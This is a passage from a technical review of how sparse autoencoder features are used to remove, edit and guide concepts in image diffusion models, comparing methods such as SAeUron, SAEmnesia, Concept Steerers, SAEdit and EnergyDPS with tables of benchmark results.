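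In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) attributed the difficulty to objects whose information is spread over several features. They trained an existing SAE further with labels from the prompts, assigning one feature to each concept. When a prompt contained the concept, an extra loss of −ln σ(v) encouraged a high raw score v for the assigned feature, where σ maps v to a value between 0 and 1. Another penalty discouraged object and style features from rising and falling together. For flowers, the best feature's association score rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404.

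SAEmnesia then applies SAeUron's scaling rule to that one feature. It removed objects in 94.7 percent of pictures, compared with 87.2 percent in the paper's own run of SAeUron. Tuning required trying 7 settings per concept instead of 210. With nine objects to remove at once, SAEmnesia succeeded in 92.4 percent of cases and SAeUron in 64 percent. However, the classifier then recognised only 60.9 percent of the concepts that should have remained with SAEmnesia, and 48.4 percent with SAeUron.

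### The same features as controls and as detectors

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on SAEmnesia, ran the most direct test of the gap between detection and control in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*. They first removed objects by steering, which here means pushing the features down with negative multipliers. They then used the same features only to find the object, and removed it by other means.

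They tested four SAEs on the 20 objects of UnlearnCanvas. The SAEs from SAeUron and SAEmnesia and a guided SAE (G-SAE) work on the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. G-SAE is a design from language models that also learns from labels. The fourth is one of the SDXL Turbo SAEs from *One-Step is Enough*. Steering with the SAeUron and SAEmnesia SAEs follows the scaling rule above. Steering with the other two subtracts a fixed multiple of the feature direction at the positions where the features detect the object.

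When the features serve only as detectors, the program marks each position where any selected feature exceeds its average activation, along with the neighbouring positions. It then replaces each marked vector with one from a randomly chosen unmarked position in the same layer, at the same step of the same picture. This replacement has no multiplier to tune, and it uses only vectors that the generator has just produced, though some are now in unusual positions.

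To see how far steering pushes activations off-distribution, the researchers generated one picture per object with the edit and one without, using each method's median multiplier. Normal activation vectors had lengths of around 100, while some edited ones reached 1,000. The researchers then had a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, flag pictures with visible artefacts: a large blob that breaks the style, a mostly uniform colour, or a ghostly silhouette on a flat background. It flagged 2 percent of unedited pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1 percent from SDXL Turbo. All figures in the table are percentages.

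| SAE | Values outside the normal range after steering | Vector lengths outside the normal range after steering | Pictures with artefacts, steering | Pictures with artefacts, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6 | 51.3 | 57.0 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0 | 44.7 | 49.8 | 15.5 |
| G-SAE | 18.8 | 99.5 | 43.1 | 22.5 |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 83.7 | 100 | 61.0 | 8.0 |

SAEmnesia damages nearly as many pictures as SAeUron, although an earlier comparison by SAEmnesia's developers found that it needs much smaller multipliers, averaging −6.6 instead of −21.3. This may be because the scaling rule also multiplies by the feature's average activation, which the supervised training tends to raise, so a smaller multiplier doesn't necessarily make a smaller edit.

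Human judges found a larger difference between steering and replacement than Qwen2-VL did. On a sample of 150 pictures, a majority of 18 people saw artefacts in 90.7 percent of those steered with SAEmnesia and 10.0 percent of those made by replacement. Qwen2-VL's figures for the same sample were 39.5 and 14.0 percent. In a second study, 26 people compared pairs of pictures. They preferred replacement in 885 of 1,183 judgements and steering in 42. In most of the rest, they judged both pictures bad, so replacement often fails too. The benefit of replacement also depended on the object. With SAeUron's features, the artefact rate fell from 98.0 to 3.9 percent for birds but only from 56.9 to 52.9 percent for dogs, and it stayed at 31.4 percent for humans.

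The two uses of the features give much closer results on the benchmark's own measures. The next table shows the percentage of pictures in which the classifier no longer recognised the removed object, and the percentages in which it still recognised other objects and the styles.

| SAE | Use of the features | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Steering | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 |
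| SAeUron | Detection and replacement | 85.4 | 81.1 | 86.6 |
| SAEmnesia | Steering | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 |
| SAEmnesia | Detection and replacement | 91.4 | 91.9 | 98.0 |
| G-SAE | Steering | 78.1 | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| G-SAE | Detection and replacement | 94.0 | 96.1 | 95.9 |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | Steering | 13.9 | 85.6 | – |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | Detection and replacement | 14.4 | 86.1 | – |

On SDXL Turbo, neither approach seems to remove anything. The classifier failed to recognise the target object in about 14 percent of pictures, but it failed at about the same rate for non-target objects. The low artefact rate of replacement therefore shows only that replacement does little damage on this model. After an edit to one block, other blocks may still generate the object.

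Features can also miss part of an object. When Cassano and colleagues overwrote only the positions where the features were active, and not the neighbouring positions, the removal rate with SAeUron's features dropped from 85.4 to 49.1 percent. It dropped to 77.8 percent with SAEmnesia's features and only to 93.3 percent with G-SAE's. Some information about the object evidently lies just outside the positions that SAeUron's features detect. Including the neighbours captures it, but with SAeUron this also lowered the recognition of other objects from 95.6 to 81.1 percent. Replacing the overwritten vectors with vectors from the nearest unmarked positions worked less well than using random ones, probably because nearby vectors still contain traces of the object.

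Cywiński and Deja state that they add the SAE's reconstruction error back after an edit, but the formula for SAeUron in *Look But Don't Touch* omits it. If the experiments also omitted it, the lost information may have caused some of the artefacts. That loss is unlikely to explain vectors ten times the normal length, though, and the formula for G-SAE and SDXL Turbo keeps the error because it edits the original vector.

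### Whether the results conflict

The studies mostly agree on the measurements. SAeUron and SAEmnesia stop the classifier from recognising the object, and *Look But Don't Touch* reports the same success rates. But the classifier also fails to recognise a cat when the picture has turned into a grey blob, so the benchmark counts some ruined pictures as successful removals. SAEmnesia tries to limit this problem in its sample pictures by using a multiplier of −1 and editing only the last 25 steps "to reduce artifacts".

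Cywiński and Deja noticed a related weakness of the classifier when they tested an attack that adds five optimised tokens to the prompt to bring a removed object back. The classifier often classified the attack as successful, but the object was still missing from the pictures they examined. The classifier's predictions had become largely random because nothing recognisable had taken the object's place. The CLIP similarity between the pictures and the object's name barely changed, from 0.233 to 0.240.

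The choice of measure matters when judging nudity removal. Over 4,703 prompts, a detector found 743 exposed body parts in pictures from unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. Steering with SAeUron's features reduced this to 18, and replacement with the same features reduced it to 21, so steering was slightly better by this count. With a single SAEmnesia feature, steering left 47 detections and replacement left 27. But in this single-feature test, Qwen2-VL found artefacts in 98 percent of the steered pictures and 39.7 percent of those made by replacement.

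*Look But Don't Touch* tests the removal of objects and nudity, so it doesn't contradict SAeUron's results on removing styles, where a multiplier of only −1 was enough. It also doesn't test adding a moderate amount of a concept, which D-Scope did with some success. It is stronger evidence against large negative multipliers than against feature directions in general.

Lei and Yao provide some evidence that smaller edits can be enough. They subtract the directions of ten features per block, each in proportion to the feature's activation, and cap the average relative change at each step at 0.2. Of 139 prompts whose unedited SDXL pictures triggered a nudity detector, only one still triggered it after the edit, because of a visible foot. The detector count doesn't measure whether the edits damaged the rest of the picture.

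Their examples also show that removing a feature's contribution doesn't determine what replaces it. Suppressing a horse or a motorcycle could produce a person with a similar outline, since the generator fixes the rough layout early. When they removed a green truck, the green spread into the background. Styles were harder to remove than objects, the opposite of what Cywiński and Deja found. Removing even 50 features per block only weakened a style such as cyberpunk, whose lighting and reflections extend over the whole scene. One possible reason is that the UnlearnCanvas generator was specially trained on the benchmark's 50 styles, which may make them easier to separate.

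### Explaining a feature by changing it

A feature's activations don't reveal what it controls, so it makes sense to change the feature and look at the result. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Activation to Intervention* for two observer networks, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They scale a feature's activation up or down at the positions where it is strongest, and a separately trained decoder turns the observer's vectors into a picture. Comparing the pictures for a weakened and a strengthened feature shows what the feature changes.

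In one example, the photographs that most strongly activated a feature showed birds with pale tail feathers, many in flight. The feature could have represented the colour, the pose or the flight. Strengthening it made the tail whiter, which suggested that it represented the colour.

To test whether these edited pictures improve explanations in general, Gu and colleagues selected 1,000 features for each combination of observer and dataset. For each feature, they chose five pairs of photographs that were similar overall but differed strongly in how much they activated the feature. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, had to predict which photograph in each pair activated the feature more, with 50 percent accuracy expected by chance. For DINOv3 on bird photographs, accuracy was 66.3 percent when the model was given only the feature's strongest examples. Adding low-activation examples raised it to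 73.0 percent, and adding the edited pictures as well raised it to 74.8 percent. Across four datasets and both observers, the edited pictures raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of eight cases and lowered it by 0.7 points in the other. They are therefore a useful supplement, but the low-activation examples helped more.

Gu and colleagues also fed the edited pictures back into the observer to check whether the feature had changed as intended. Features of individual patches moved in the right direction in only 64.4 percent of cases. Some of the failures may come from the decoder, which can lose part of the edit.

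Control was more reliable for features that describe the whole picture. The decoder doesn't take the observer's summary vector as input, so Gu and colleagues changed these features indirectly, through the patch features that most influenced each target feature. They combined the directions of those patch features, weighting each by how strongly the target responds to it. The target moved in the intended direction in 87.0 percent of cases. Combinations of more than 32 patch features changed the target more selectively than the plain gradient did, and they kept working at strengths where following the gradient ruined the picture.

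## Changing features in the embedding that conditions the generator

A user can change the generator's condition, the vectors that describe what to draw, without editing activations inside the denoising network. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the condition consists of 77 text vectors of 768 numbers each, one for every token (a word or part of a word), with padding after short prompts. Some other generators accept a CLIP embedding of a picture, which is a single vector. In both cases, the user changes the vectors along SAE feature directions and then runs the generator as usual.

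### Features of a whole picture

*Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (Daujotas, 2024), an early demonstration, trained an SAE on the CLIP embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet pictures. Each embedding has 1,280 numbers. Of the SAE's 163,840 features, about 58,000 were live, and they represented things such as dog breeds, times of day and the presence of two of something. To edit a picture, the program encodes it with CLIP, changes some of the feature activations and adds back the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. Kandinsky 2.2, an open-source diffusion model, then generates a picture from the new embedding. Users could change the time of day, move the subject of one photo into another, or stack hundreds of edits.

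Daujotas also made a preview icon for each feature by adding it to the same template picture at 7.5 times its highest activation in the dataset. A person judged that 88 percent of 200 randomly chosen icons clearly showed the intended change. Features for written text and fine compression artefacts had almost no visible effect. These features were active for some photographs, so the CLIP embedding carries some information about text and compression artefacts, but Kandinsky apparently makes little use of it.

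Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) got less favourable results in a larger test, reported in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. They used UnCLIP, a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 conditioned on a CLIP image embedding. They set one feature at a time to 50 and kept all the others at zero or at their values for a blank white picture. They then used DINOv2 to compare each generated image with the 16 photographs that activated the feature most. They also scored how well each of the 65,536 features matched a named concept.

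Kulkarni and colleagues report that only 11.9 percent of the features scored above average on both measures. Among features that matched a concept better than average, 45 percent also had above-average control over the picture, compared with 58 percent of the rest. A clear meaning therefore did not indicate good control. The test may be harsher than Daujotas's because it uses the same value, 50, for every feature and either discards the rest of the embedding or replaces it with the embedding of a blank picture. The edited pictures were often noisy.

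The SAE may also have no feature for the concept a user wants. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a similar SAE on ImageNet, and it had no feature for 27 to 45 percent of the concepts in two lists drawn from the same dataset. They removed the least useful features and trained new ones for concepts the user names. On UnCLIP, this raised the average similarity to the matching photographs only from 0.642 to 0.659.

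### Removing a concept from the prompt

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, worked with text. They trained an SAE with 3,072 features on the tenth of the 12 layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. To steer, they write a short concept prompt, such as "winter", and add its features to the user's prompt:

x′ = x + λ · D · z(concept)

Here x is the list of token vectors for the user's prompt, z(concept) holds the feature activations for the concept prompt, and D is the SAE's decoder matrix. A positive λ adds the concept and a negative one removes it. The formula uses all the features of the concept prompt, so nobody has to choose one. Kim and Ghadiyaram switch TopK off for this step because it discarded useful information. The toy SAE in the first section overshot when all its features stayed on, so λ = −0.5 does not necessarily remove half of a concept.

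The method was tested on I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. The table shows how often a detector found nudity in the resulting images.

| λ | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with nudity (percent) | 17.80 | 2.59 | 1.23 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The first fifth of λ's range accounts for 87 percent of the total drop, so equal steps in λ have very unequal effects by this measure. Pictures for ordinary captions changed a little, with FID rising from 16.71 to 18.67. In a study with 22 people, 44.9 percent of choices favoured the original version of a harmless picture and 44.7 percent the steered one. Violence was harder to remove, with its rate on prompts designed to provoke it falling from 99.6 to 43.7 percent.

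Using every feature of a concept prompt can change more than the user wants. He, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Neuron Works*, therefore look for a single feature, which they call a neuron. Their method, SNCE, has three steps:

1. A language model writes 100 pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman".
2. The program keeps the features that are active on the prompts with the concept and inactive on their counterparts. It ranks them by how often they are active, multiplied by their average activation.
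3. During generation, it takes the top feature's activation on a list of words for the concept, multiplies it by 0.8, and subtracts that amount of the feature's direction from the prompt's vectors.

On I2P, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in pictures from the unmodified generator, 25 after SNCE removed one feature and 17 after it removed 20. One version of SNCE reduced the count from 304 to 7 when feet, bellies and armpits were excluded. Using 20 features instead of one raised FID on ordinary captions from 15.85 to 16.64. For violence, SNCE lowered the detection rate from 40.1 to 17.7 percent, while RECE, which edits the generator's weights, lowered it to 14.2 percent. A concept as broad as violence may not correspond to any one feature.

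SNCE had a nudity rate of 1.50 percent on I2P at a strength of 1.0. This can't be compared with the 0.36 percent for Concept Steerers, because ESD, which both papers tested, scored 14.0 percent in one and 2.87 percent in the other.

### Matching the edit to the prompt

Concept Steerers and SNCE subtract the same amount whether or not the prompt contains the concept. Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, measure the concept first. They wanted to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from drawing a particular celebrity without affecting similar people. For each token position, they compute a unit vector d that points from the average feature activations on other prompts, μ, to the average on prompts with the celebrity's name. It uses only the 48 features that best separate the two groups. For a token with feature activations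 z, the edit is

α = max((z − μ) · d, 0)

z′ = z − s · α · d

where s is a strength between 0 and 1. If a token lies 5 units beyond μ in the direction of the celebrity, s = 0.5 leaves 2.5 units and s = 1 leaves none. A token at −1 stays as it is. The edit therefore can't overshoot in the way that the negative multipliers inside the denoising network do. This guarantee applies to the edited list of feature activations. Encoding the edited text vector again can give other values, for the same reason that clamping misses its target.

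Shivam and colleagues used a face-recognition network to test the removal of eight celebrities. With the edit at full strength, the faces generated for a removed celebrity had an average similarity of 0.160 to the unedited generator's version of that person, while related celebrities kept a similarity of 0.760. The network found no face in 20.8 percent of the pictures of removed people, so the edit sometimes destroyed the face instead of changing it.

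They also computed a score that subtracts the damage to images of other people from the success of the removal. Their method scored 0.636 with the face network, while Concept Steerers scored −0.077. The scores were close with CLIP, at 0.296 and 0.279. CLIP also responds to backgrounds and clothing, so the face score is more relevant here.

The same edit also works when applied directly to the text vectors, without an SAE. It removed the target slightly better, with a score of 0.399 compared with 0.387 with the SAE. But it preserved the faces of related celebrities less well, with a similarity of 0.722 compared with 0.848. This fits the results from inside the generator, where SAEs helped most with selective edits.

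### Changing one word gradually

In *SAEdit*, Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) edit a single token and aim to make the strength of the edit smoothly adjustable. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on the output of T5, a text encoder that FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 both use. To find a direction for laughing, they compare prompts such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing". For each feature, they take the highest activation among the tokens of each prompt and divide the value for the second prompt by the value for the first. A feature that goes from 0.1 to 3 has a ratio of 30 and probably represents the change, while they discard one that goes from 4 to 5, a ratio of 1.25. They repeat this with 100 pairs of prompts and extract the main direction that the results share.

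The program then adds ω times this direction to the features of the word "woman", decodes the result and replaces the original token with it. It starts from the same noise as the original picture, which helps to preserve the layout. In a picture of two people, Kamenetsky and colleagues made the woman laugh and the man look older, each with a separate scale. At ω = 0, their formula returns the SAE's reconstruction of the original token, which differs slightly from the token itself, although they write that it recovers the original.

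The strength of the edit grows during generation, so that the early steps can settle the layout first:

ωₜ = min(exp(t · ω) − 1, 15ω)

If t counts the steps from the start, ω = 0.1 gives a strength of 0.65 at step 5 and reaches the cap of 1.5 by step 10. Doubling ω to 0.2 gives 1.72 at step 5 and reaches the cap of 3 by step 7. The strength at a given step is therefore not proportional to ω. A four-step generator would not reach the cap at either setting.

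Kamenetsky and colleagues tested 432 combinations of an edit and a picture of people. They used LPIPS to measure how much the picture changed and another AI model to judge how well the result fitted the new description. Of the methods they compared, SAEdit best balanced preserving the picture with fitting the description. In 390 pairwise judgements, raters preferred it overall to Concept Sliders, which trains a small add-on for every edit, 71 percent of the time. They preferred it to FluxSpace, which needs no training, 93 percent of the time, but judged it better at preserving the original picture only 59 percent of the time.

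Unusual combinations of properties caused failures. Adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green made it look like a cartoon. A direction that isolates one property in the text encoder can't prevent this if the generator links that property to another.

### What an edited embedding leaves undetermined

Editing the embedding takes little computation. The program can compute the edited embedding once and use it with any sampler and any number of steps, unless the strength changes with the step, as in SAEdit. Concept Steerers added 0.14 seconds to the 3.02 seconds that Stable Diffusion 1.4 needed for a picture. TraSCE, a removal method that computes gradients during generation, took 15.62 seconds in total.

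An edit can also carry over to another generator with the same text encoder. Kamenetsky and colleagues used their FLUX directions on Stable Diffusion 3.5 without retraining, although they show only examples. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), Olson, Hinck and colleagues found Stable Diffusion 3.5 much harder to steer than version 1.4. They attribute this to version 3.5's three text encoders. They trained one SAE on the output of all three, and many of its features had no clear meaning. Working with T5 alone may be easier. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) also edits the T5 embeddings of Stable Diffusion 3.5, after training on only about 1,500 prompts.

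Position is much harder to control. The embedding has no grid of image positions, so a user can't apply a mask to it as they can to a layer of the generator. Choosing a token selects a subject, but the noise and the denoising network determine where it appears. Kim and Ghadiyaram turned a close-up of a dog into a picture of the whole animal with the concept prompt "full shot", so the method can make changes to composition that a few words can describe. They leave steering a selected region to future work.

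The embedding also has limited influence on fine detail because the prompt matters little in the last steps, as Mazur and colleagues' FLUX graphs showed. The same embedding can produce many pictures from different starting noise. Strengthening "furry" can increase the typical amount of fur, but the amount will still vary from picture to picture.

Setting a feature to a given value in the embedding doesn't guarantee that the finished picture will produce that activation. Text encoder features have no activation on the picture, because the encoder takes only text as input. A CLIP image feature could easily be checked by encoding the finished picture with the same CLIP model and SAE, then comparing the feature's activation with the requested value. None of these studies reports doing this. Daujotas relied on human judgement, and Kulkarni and colleagues compared the pictures with photographs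 using DINOv2.

Olson and colleagues used CLIP to compare their edited pictures with text. The unedited pictures had a similarity of 0.264 to their prompts. After editing, the similarity was 0.216 to the original prompt and 0.228 to the prompt with the new attribute added. The attribute was therefore detectable, but the edited pictures matched the extended prompt less well than the unedited pictures had matched the original one.

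The closest evidence comes from a test by Gu and colleagues. They didn't check whether features reached a particular value, but patch features often failed to move even in the intended direction. For Daujotas's icons, the gap between the requested and actual values was probably large, because a recognisable picture is unlikely to activate a feature 7.5 times as strongly as any of 1.4 million photographs did.

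## Guiding sampling by the gradient of an activation

With guidance, the program estimates the finished picture at every denoising step, measures the unit's activation on it, and changes the sample to move the activation in the direction the user wants. The picture is therefore compared with the request throughout sampling, whereas an embedding is edited before sampling starts and no comparison follows. Guidance doesn't overwrite any activations, so the unit can belong to an observer network that isn't used to generate the picture.

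### From Bayes' rule to a correction

The score function of a distribution p(x) is the gradient of ln p(x), the direction in which a small change to x raises ln p(x) fastest. A diffusion model's noise prediction ε̂ provides the score function for the noisy samples at step t:

∇ ln p(xₜ) ≈ −ε̂ / √(1 − aₜ)

Suppose the user wants pictures with a property y. By Bayes' rule, p(xₜ | y) = p(xₜ) · p(y | xₜ) / p(y). The last factor doesn't depend on xₜ, so it disappears from the gradient of the logarithm:

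∇ ln p(xₜ | y) = ∇ ln p(xₜ) + ∇ ln p(y | xₜ)

In classifier guidance, a classifier trained on noisy pictures supplies the second term. Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, replaced it with −∇E, where the energy E can be any differentiable function that is low for the pictures the user wants. The corrected noise prediction is then

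ε̃ = ε̂ + √(1 − aₜ) · ∇E

Let s be the unit's activation. With E = −βs, the target is the tilted distribution from the soft-constraint principle. Choosing E = (λ/2)(s − c)² instead steers sampling toward an image whose activation is close to c.

In the pixel example from the first section, the noisy pixel was −0.2, aₜ was 0.64 and the predicted noise was −0.9, which gave a clean estimate of 0.425. If the energy falls by 0.5 per unit of brightness, ∇E is −0.5 and the corrected noise prediction is −0.9 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = −1.2. The clean estimate rises to (−0.2 + 0.72) / 0.8 = 0.65, so the pixel becomes brighter.

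### The algorithm

At each denoising step, the program does the following:

1. It runs the denoiser on the current sample xₜ and computes the clean-image estimate x̂₀.
2. If the generator is a latent diffusion model, it decodes x̂₀ into a picture.
3. It resizes the picture for the observer network, runs the observer and reads the unit's activation s.
4. It computes a loss from s, such as −s or (s − c)².
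5. It backpropagates the loss through the observer, the decoder and the denoiser. This gives the gradient with respect to xₜ, one number for each value in the sample.
6. It takes an ordinary denoising step and subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the result.

*Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2025) writes out the gradient calculation for latent models in this way. In step 6, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues change the noise prediction instead of the next sample, which has a similar effect. Every operation between xₜ and the loss has to be differentiable, including the resizing. For example, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues shrink a 256 × 256 colour image to a 100 × 100 greyscale one because their observer takes input in that format.

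The observer can be an ordinary network trained on clean pictures, because it receives x̂₀ instead of the noisy sample. This was essential for Pierzchlewicz and colleagues, whose observer predicts the responses of neurons in monkeys' brains. Training it on noisy pictures would have required showing noisy pictures to the monkeys.

### Maximising an activation or aiming for a value

The loss −s corresponds to the tilt described earlier and always pushes with the same weight, while the gradient of (s − c)², which is 2(s − c)∇s, vanishes at the target. For c = 5, the weights on ∇s are:

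| Current activation s | Push with loss −s | Push with loss (s − 5)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | −2 |

Many programs rescale the gradient, which can undo this advantage. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues always scale it to length 1 and multiply it by a constant. This works well for maximisation, but with the squared loss the push would be as strong at an activation of 4.99 as at 1, so the sample could jump back and forth across the target.

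The gradient also vanishes where ∇s is zero, however far the activation is from the target. This is a particular problem for SAE features, because TopK sets most of them to zero at most positions. If a feature is inactive everywhere in the estimated picture, a small change to the picture usually leaves it inactive, so the program has no direction to follow. The program could instead use the feature's raw score, which still has a gradient, until the feature becomes active.

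The program has to keep measuring the activation until sampling ends, even after the activation reaches its target. A gradient of zero means that the current estimate has the requested activation, but later steps add detail that can change that activation.

The squared loss also works when the target is more than one number. *Spectral Guidance for Flexible and Efficient Control of Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the squared distance to a target mask to control which parts of a picture an object covers.

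### Errors from early estimates

Because an early clean-image estimate is an average of many possible pictures, its activation can differ from the activation of every one of them. Suppose a picture is a single pixel, which is either −1 or 1 with equal probability, and a unit outputs the square of the pixel. Both possible pictures have an activation of 1. But when the sample is very noisy, the estimated pixel is close to 0, and so is its activation. Guidance toward an activation of 1 would then push the pixel away from 0, even though the finished picture would have that activation without guidance.

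A unit that responds to fine fur has a similar problem early in sampling, when the estimate is too blurred to show any fur. These blurred estimates also differ from the images the observer was trained on, so its gradient may be unreliable.

Exact guidance towards a tilted distribution would use the gradient of

ln (average of exp(βs(x₀)))

where the average runs over all the clean pictures x₀ that could have produced xₜ, weighted by their probability. The algorithm replaces this expression with βs(x̂₀). In the one-pixel example, the exact expression always equals β, so its gradient is zero and the program would correctly do nothing. Towards the end of sampling, the possible pictures are nearly identical and the two expressions almost agree.

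Zhou and colleagues prove that the exact correction would produce the tilted distribution. Their sampler, EnergyDPS, uses the shortcut instead, and they don't measure the shortcut's error on real pictures. Another network could learn the exact correction, but they rejected this option because it would require separate training for each feature and each guidance strength.

Some methods estimate the average without such training. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) proposes drawing a set of clean pictures and weighting them to approximate the average. *Spectral Guidance* evaluates the desired quantity on clean reference pictures in advance, then uses the results to estimate its expected value for a noisy sample. In the one-pixel example, that expected value is 1, which is correct. Both methods need pictures similar to the one the generator is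 drawing, which are harder to find for an unusual request.

### The cost of the gradient

At each guided step, backpropagation passes through every network between the loss and the sample, and it needs the intermediate activations of each. For a latent model, these networks are the observer, the decoder and the denoiser. Szokalski and Modrzejewski found that including the decoder made their optimisation roughly ten times slower. They also avoid the decoder because its convolutional blocks can add checkerboard patterns to the gradient.

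*Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion* (2026) estimates a direction without backpropagation. The program makes several small changes to a latent image, scores each result and adds up the changes, weighted by how much they improved the score:

weight of change i = (Rᵢ − R) / (R₁ + … + R_N + R)

Here R is the original score and Rᵢ is the score after change i. If R is 2 and two changes give scores of 3 and 1, their weights are 1/6 and −1/6. The program moves along the first change and against the second. The method also works with observers that aren't differentiable. But each change needs its own evaluation, and a few random changes test very few of the ways a latent image with 16,384 numbers can vary.

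### Model neurons of the visual cortex

Pierzchlewicz and colleagues wanted to find the pictures that most excite neurons in V4, an area of the visual cortex. They used models that predict the responses of 1,244 macaque neurons. The older type, the Gaussian model, assumes that each neuron always responds to the same place in the picture. Their new attention model lets that place change with the picture and predicts responses better.

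They guided a diffusion model trained on ImageNet to maximise the response of one model neuron at a time. The paper defines the energy as the neuron's response, but it should be the negative of the response, because guidance lowers the energy. For comparison, they also optimised pixels directly by gradient ascent for 1,000 steps. For each of 90 neurons, they tested the resulting pictures on separately trained models of the same type and of the other type.

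| Pictures made for | Tested on | Gradient ascent | Energy guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model | Gaussian model | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| Attention model | Gaussian model | 4.42 | 5.50 |
| Attention model | Attention model | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Gaussian model | Attention model | 5.51 | 6.53 |

The numbers are average predicted responses. Guidance gave higher values in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in all but the first. It also took 46 seconds per picture instead of 219. However, pictures made for one type of model excited the other type only about half as strongly as that type's own pictures did. So even when a diffusion model keeps the pictures natural, much of a high activation can come from peculiarities of the model being measured.

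The method maximises the response and has no target value. Its guidance strength trades activation against naturalness, and stronger guidance produced higher predicted responses.

### Optimising the finished picture

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2024) avoids the blurry estimate by measuring the activation on the finished picture. Its sampler adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise and the prompt vectors determine the result. The program generates a picture with Stable Diffusion, measures the loss, and backpropagates through the decoder and all the denoising steps. It then adjusts the starting noise and the vectors for the prompt and the blank prompt, and generates the picture again. The vectors can differ from one denoising step to the next.

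Storing the activations of the whole process would take too much memory, so the program discards most of them and recomputes them during backpropagation. The program also needs a good starting point. To visualise a neuron, Augustin and colleagues had an AI model list the objects in the training pictures that activate the neuron most. They then generated pictures of each object and started from the prompt whose pictures gave the highest average activation.

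This guidance could be very selective. Four neurons in the last layer of an image classifier all responded to some kind of water. Maximising each one gave it an average activation between 12.7 and 18.2, while the other three averaged 2.7 or less.

Augustin and colleagues also edited real photographs to change a neuron's activation, while penalising changes to the main object. One neuron responded to sand and influenced whether the classifier recognised a fiddler crab.

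| Version of the photograph | Neuron's activation | Confidence in "fiddler crab" |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron minimised | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Original | 2.24 | 0.93 |
| Neuron maximised | 5.74 | 0.99 |

An earlier method that changes the pixels directly raised the same neuron's activation to 9.76, but the picture showed mostly artificial patterns and the confidence fell to 0.00. Augustin and colleagues only maximise or minimise neurons. Their method could also use a squared loss, and it would then reduce the error measured on the actual picture. However, it has to generate the picture many times instead of once.

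### EnergyDPS on DINOv3 features

EnergyDPS guides a single sampling run and targets SAE features in an observer network. Zhou and colleagues trained their SAE on one layer of a convolutional version of DINOv3, using a million ImageNet images. They call it a transcoder, but it reconstructs its own input like an ordinary SAE, except that its encoder also uses neighbouring positions. It keeps 64 features active at each position and explains 85 percent of the variance.

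The paper compares EnergyDPS with MACO, the activation-maximisation method described earlier, and DiffExplainer, which optimises a few prompt vectors for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Every method was tuned to reach similar activations on 100 random features, so the comparison is about image quality. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality, and higher is better for both. Four people also rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of four pictures showed a shared concept.

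| Measure | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.51 | 15.34 | 16.20 |
| QualiCLIP | 0.423 | 0.326 | 0.579 |
| NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Human rating | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Seconds per picture | 48 | 217 | 96 |
| GPU memory (MiB) | 7,765 | 26,471 | 14,567 |

On average, the human raters scored EnergyDPS clearly higher than MACO, but they disagreed about how much higher. One gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. The advantage also depends on the layer. In an earlier layer, EnergyDPS scored 0.719 on QualiCLIP and MACO 0.444, but in a later one they were nearly equal, at 0.428 and 0.427.

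Zhou and colleagues also used EnergyDPS to generate images for 100 random neurons and 100 random SAE features. GPT-5.4 rated the images for interpretability, and the average was 2.24 for neurons and 2.90 for features. It rated 74 percent of the features above 2.5, compared with 28 percent of the neurons. Both sets used the same sampler, so the gap probably reflects a difference between neurons and features, although the test relied on a single AI rater.

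The diffusion model in EnergyDPS works on pixels, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through a decoder, and the method avoids the problem of patterns that a decoder can't produce. But this model was trained on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels and doesn't take a prompt, so a user can ask for a picture with a certain activation but not for a dog with a certain amount of fur. A latent model such as Stable Diffusion accepts prompts and makes larger pictures, but guiding it requires backpropagating through its decoder.

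A second energy can partly replace the prompt. Zhou and colleagues added a CLIP score for a description of a great white shark to the feature's activation:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x) + ηf(x))

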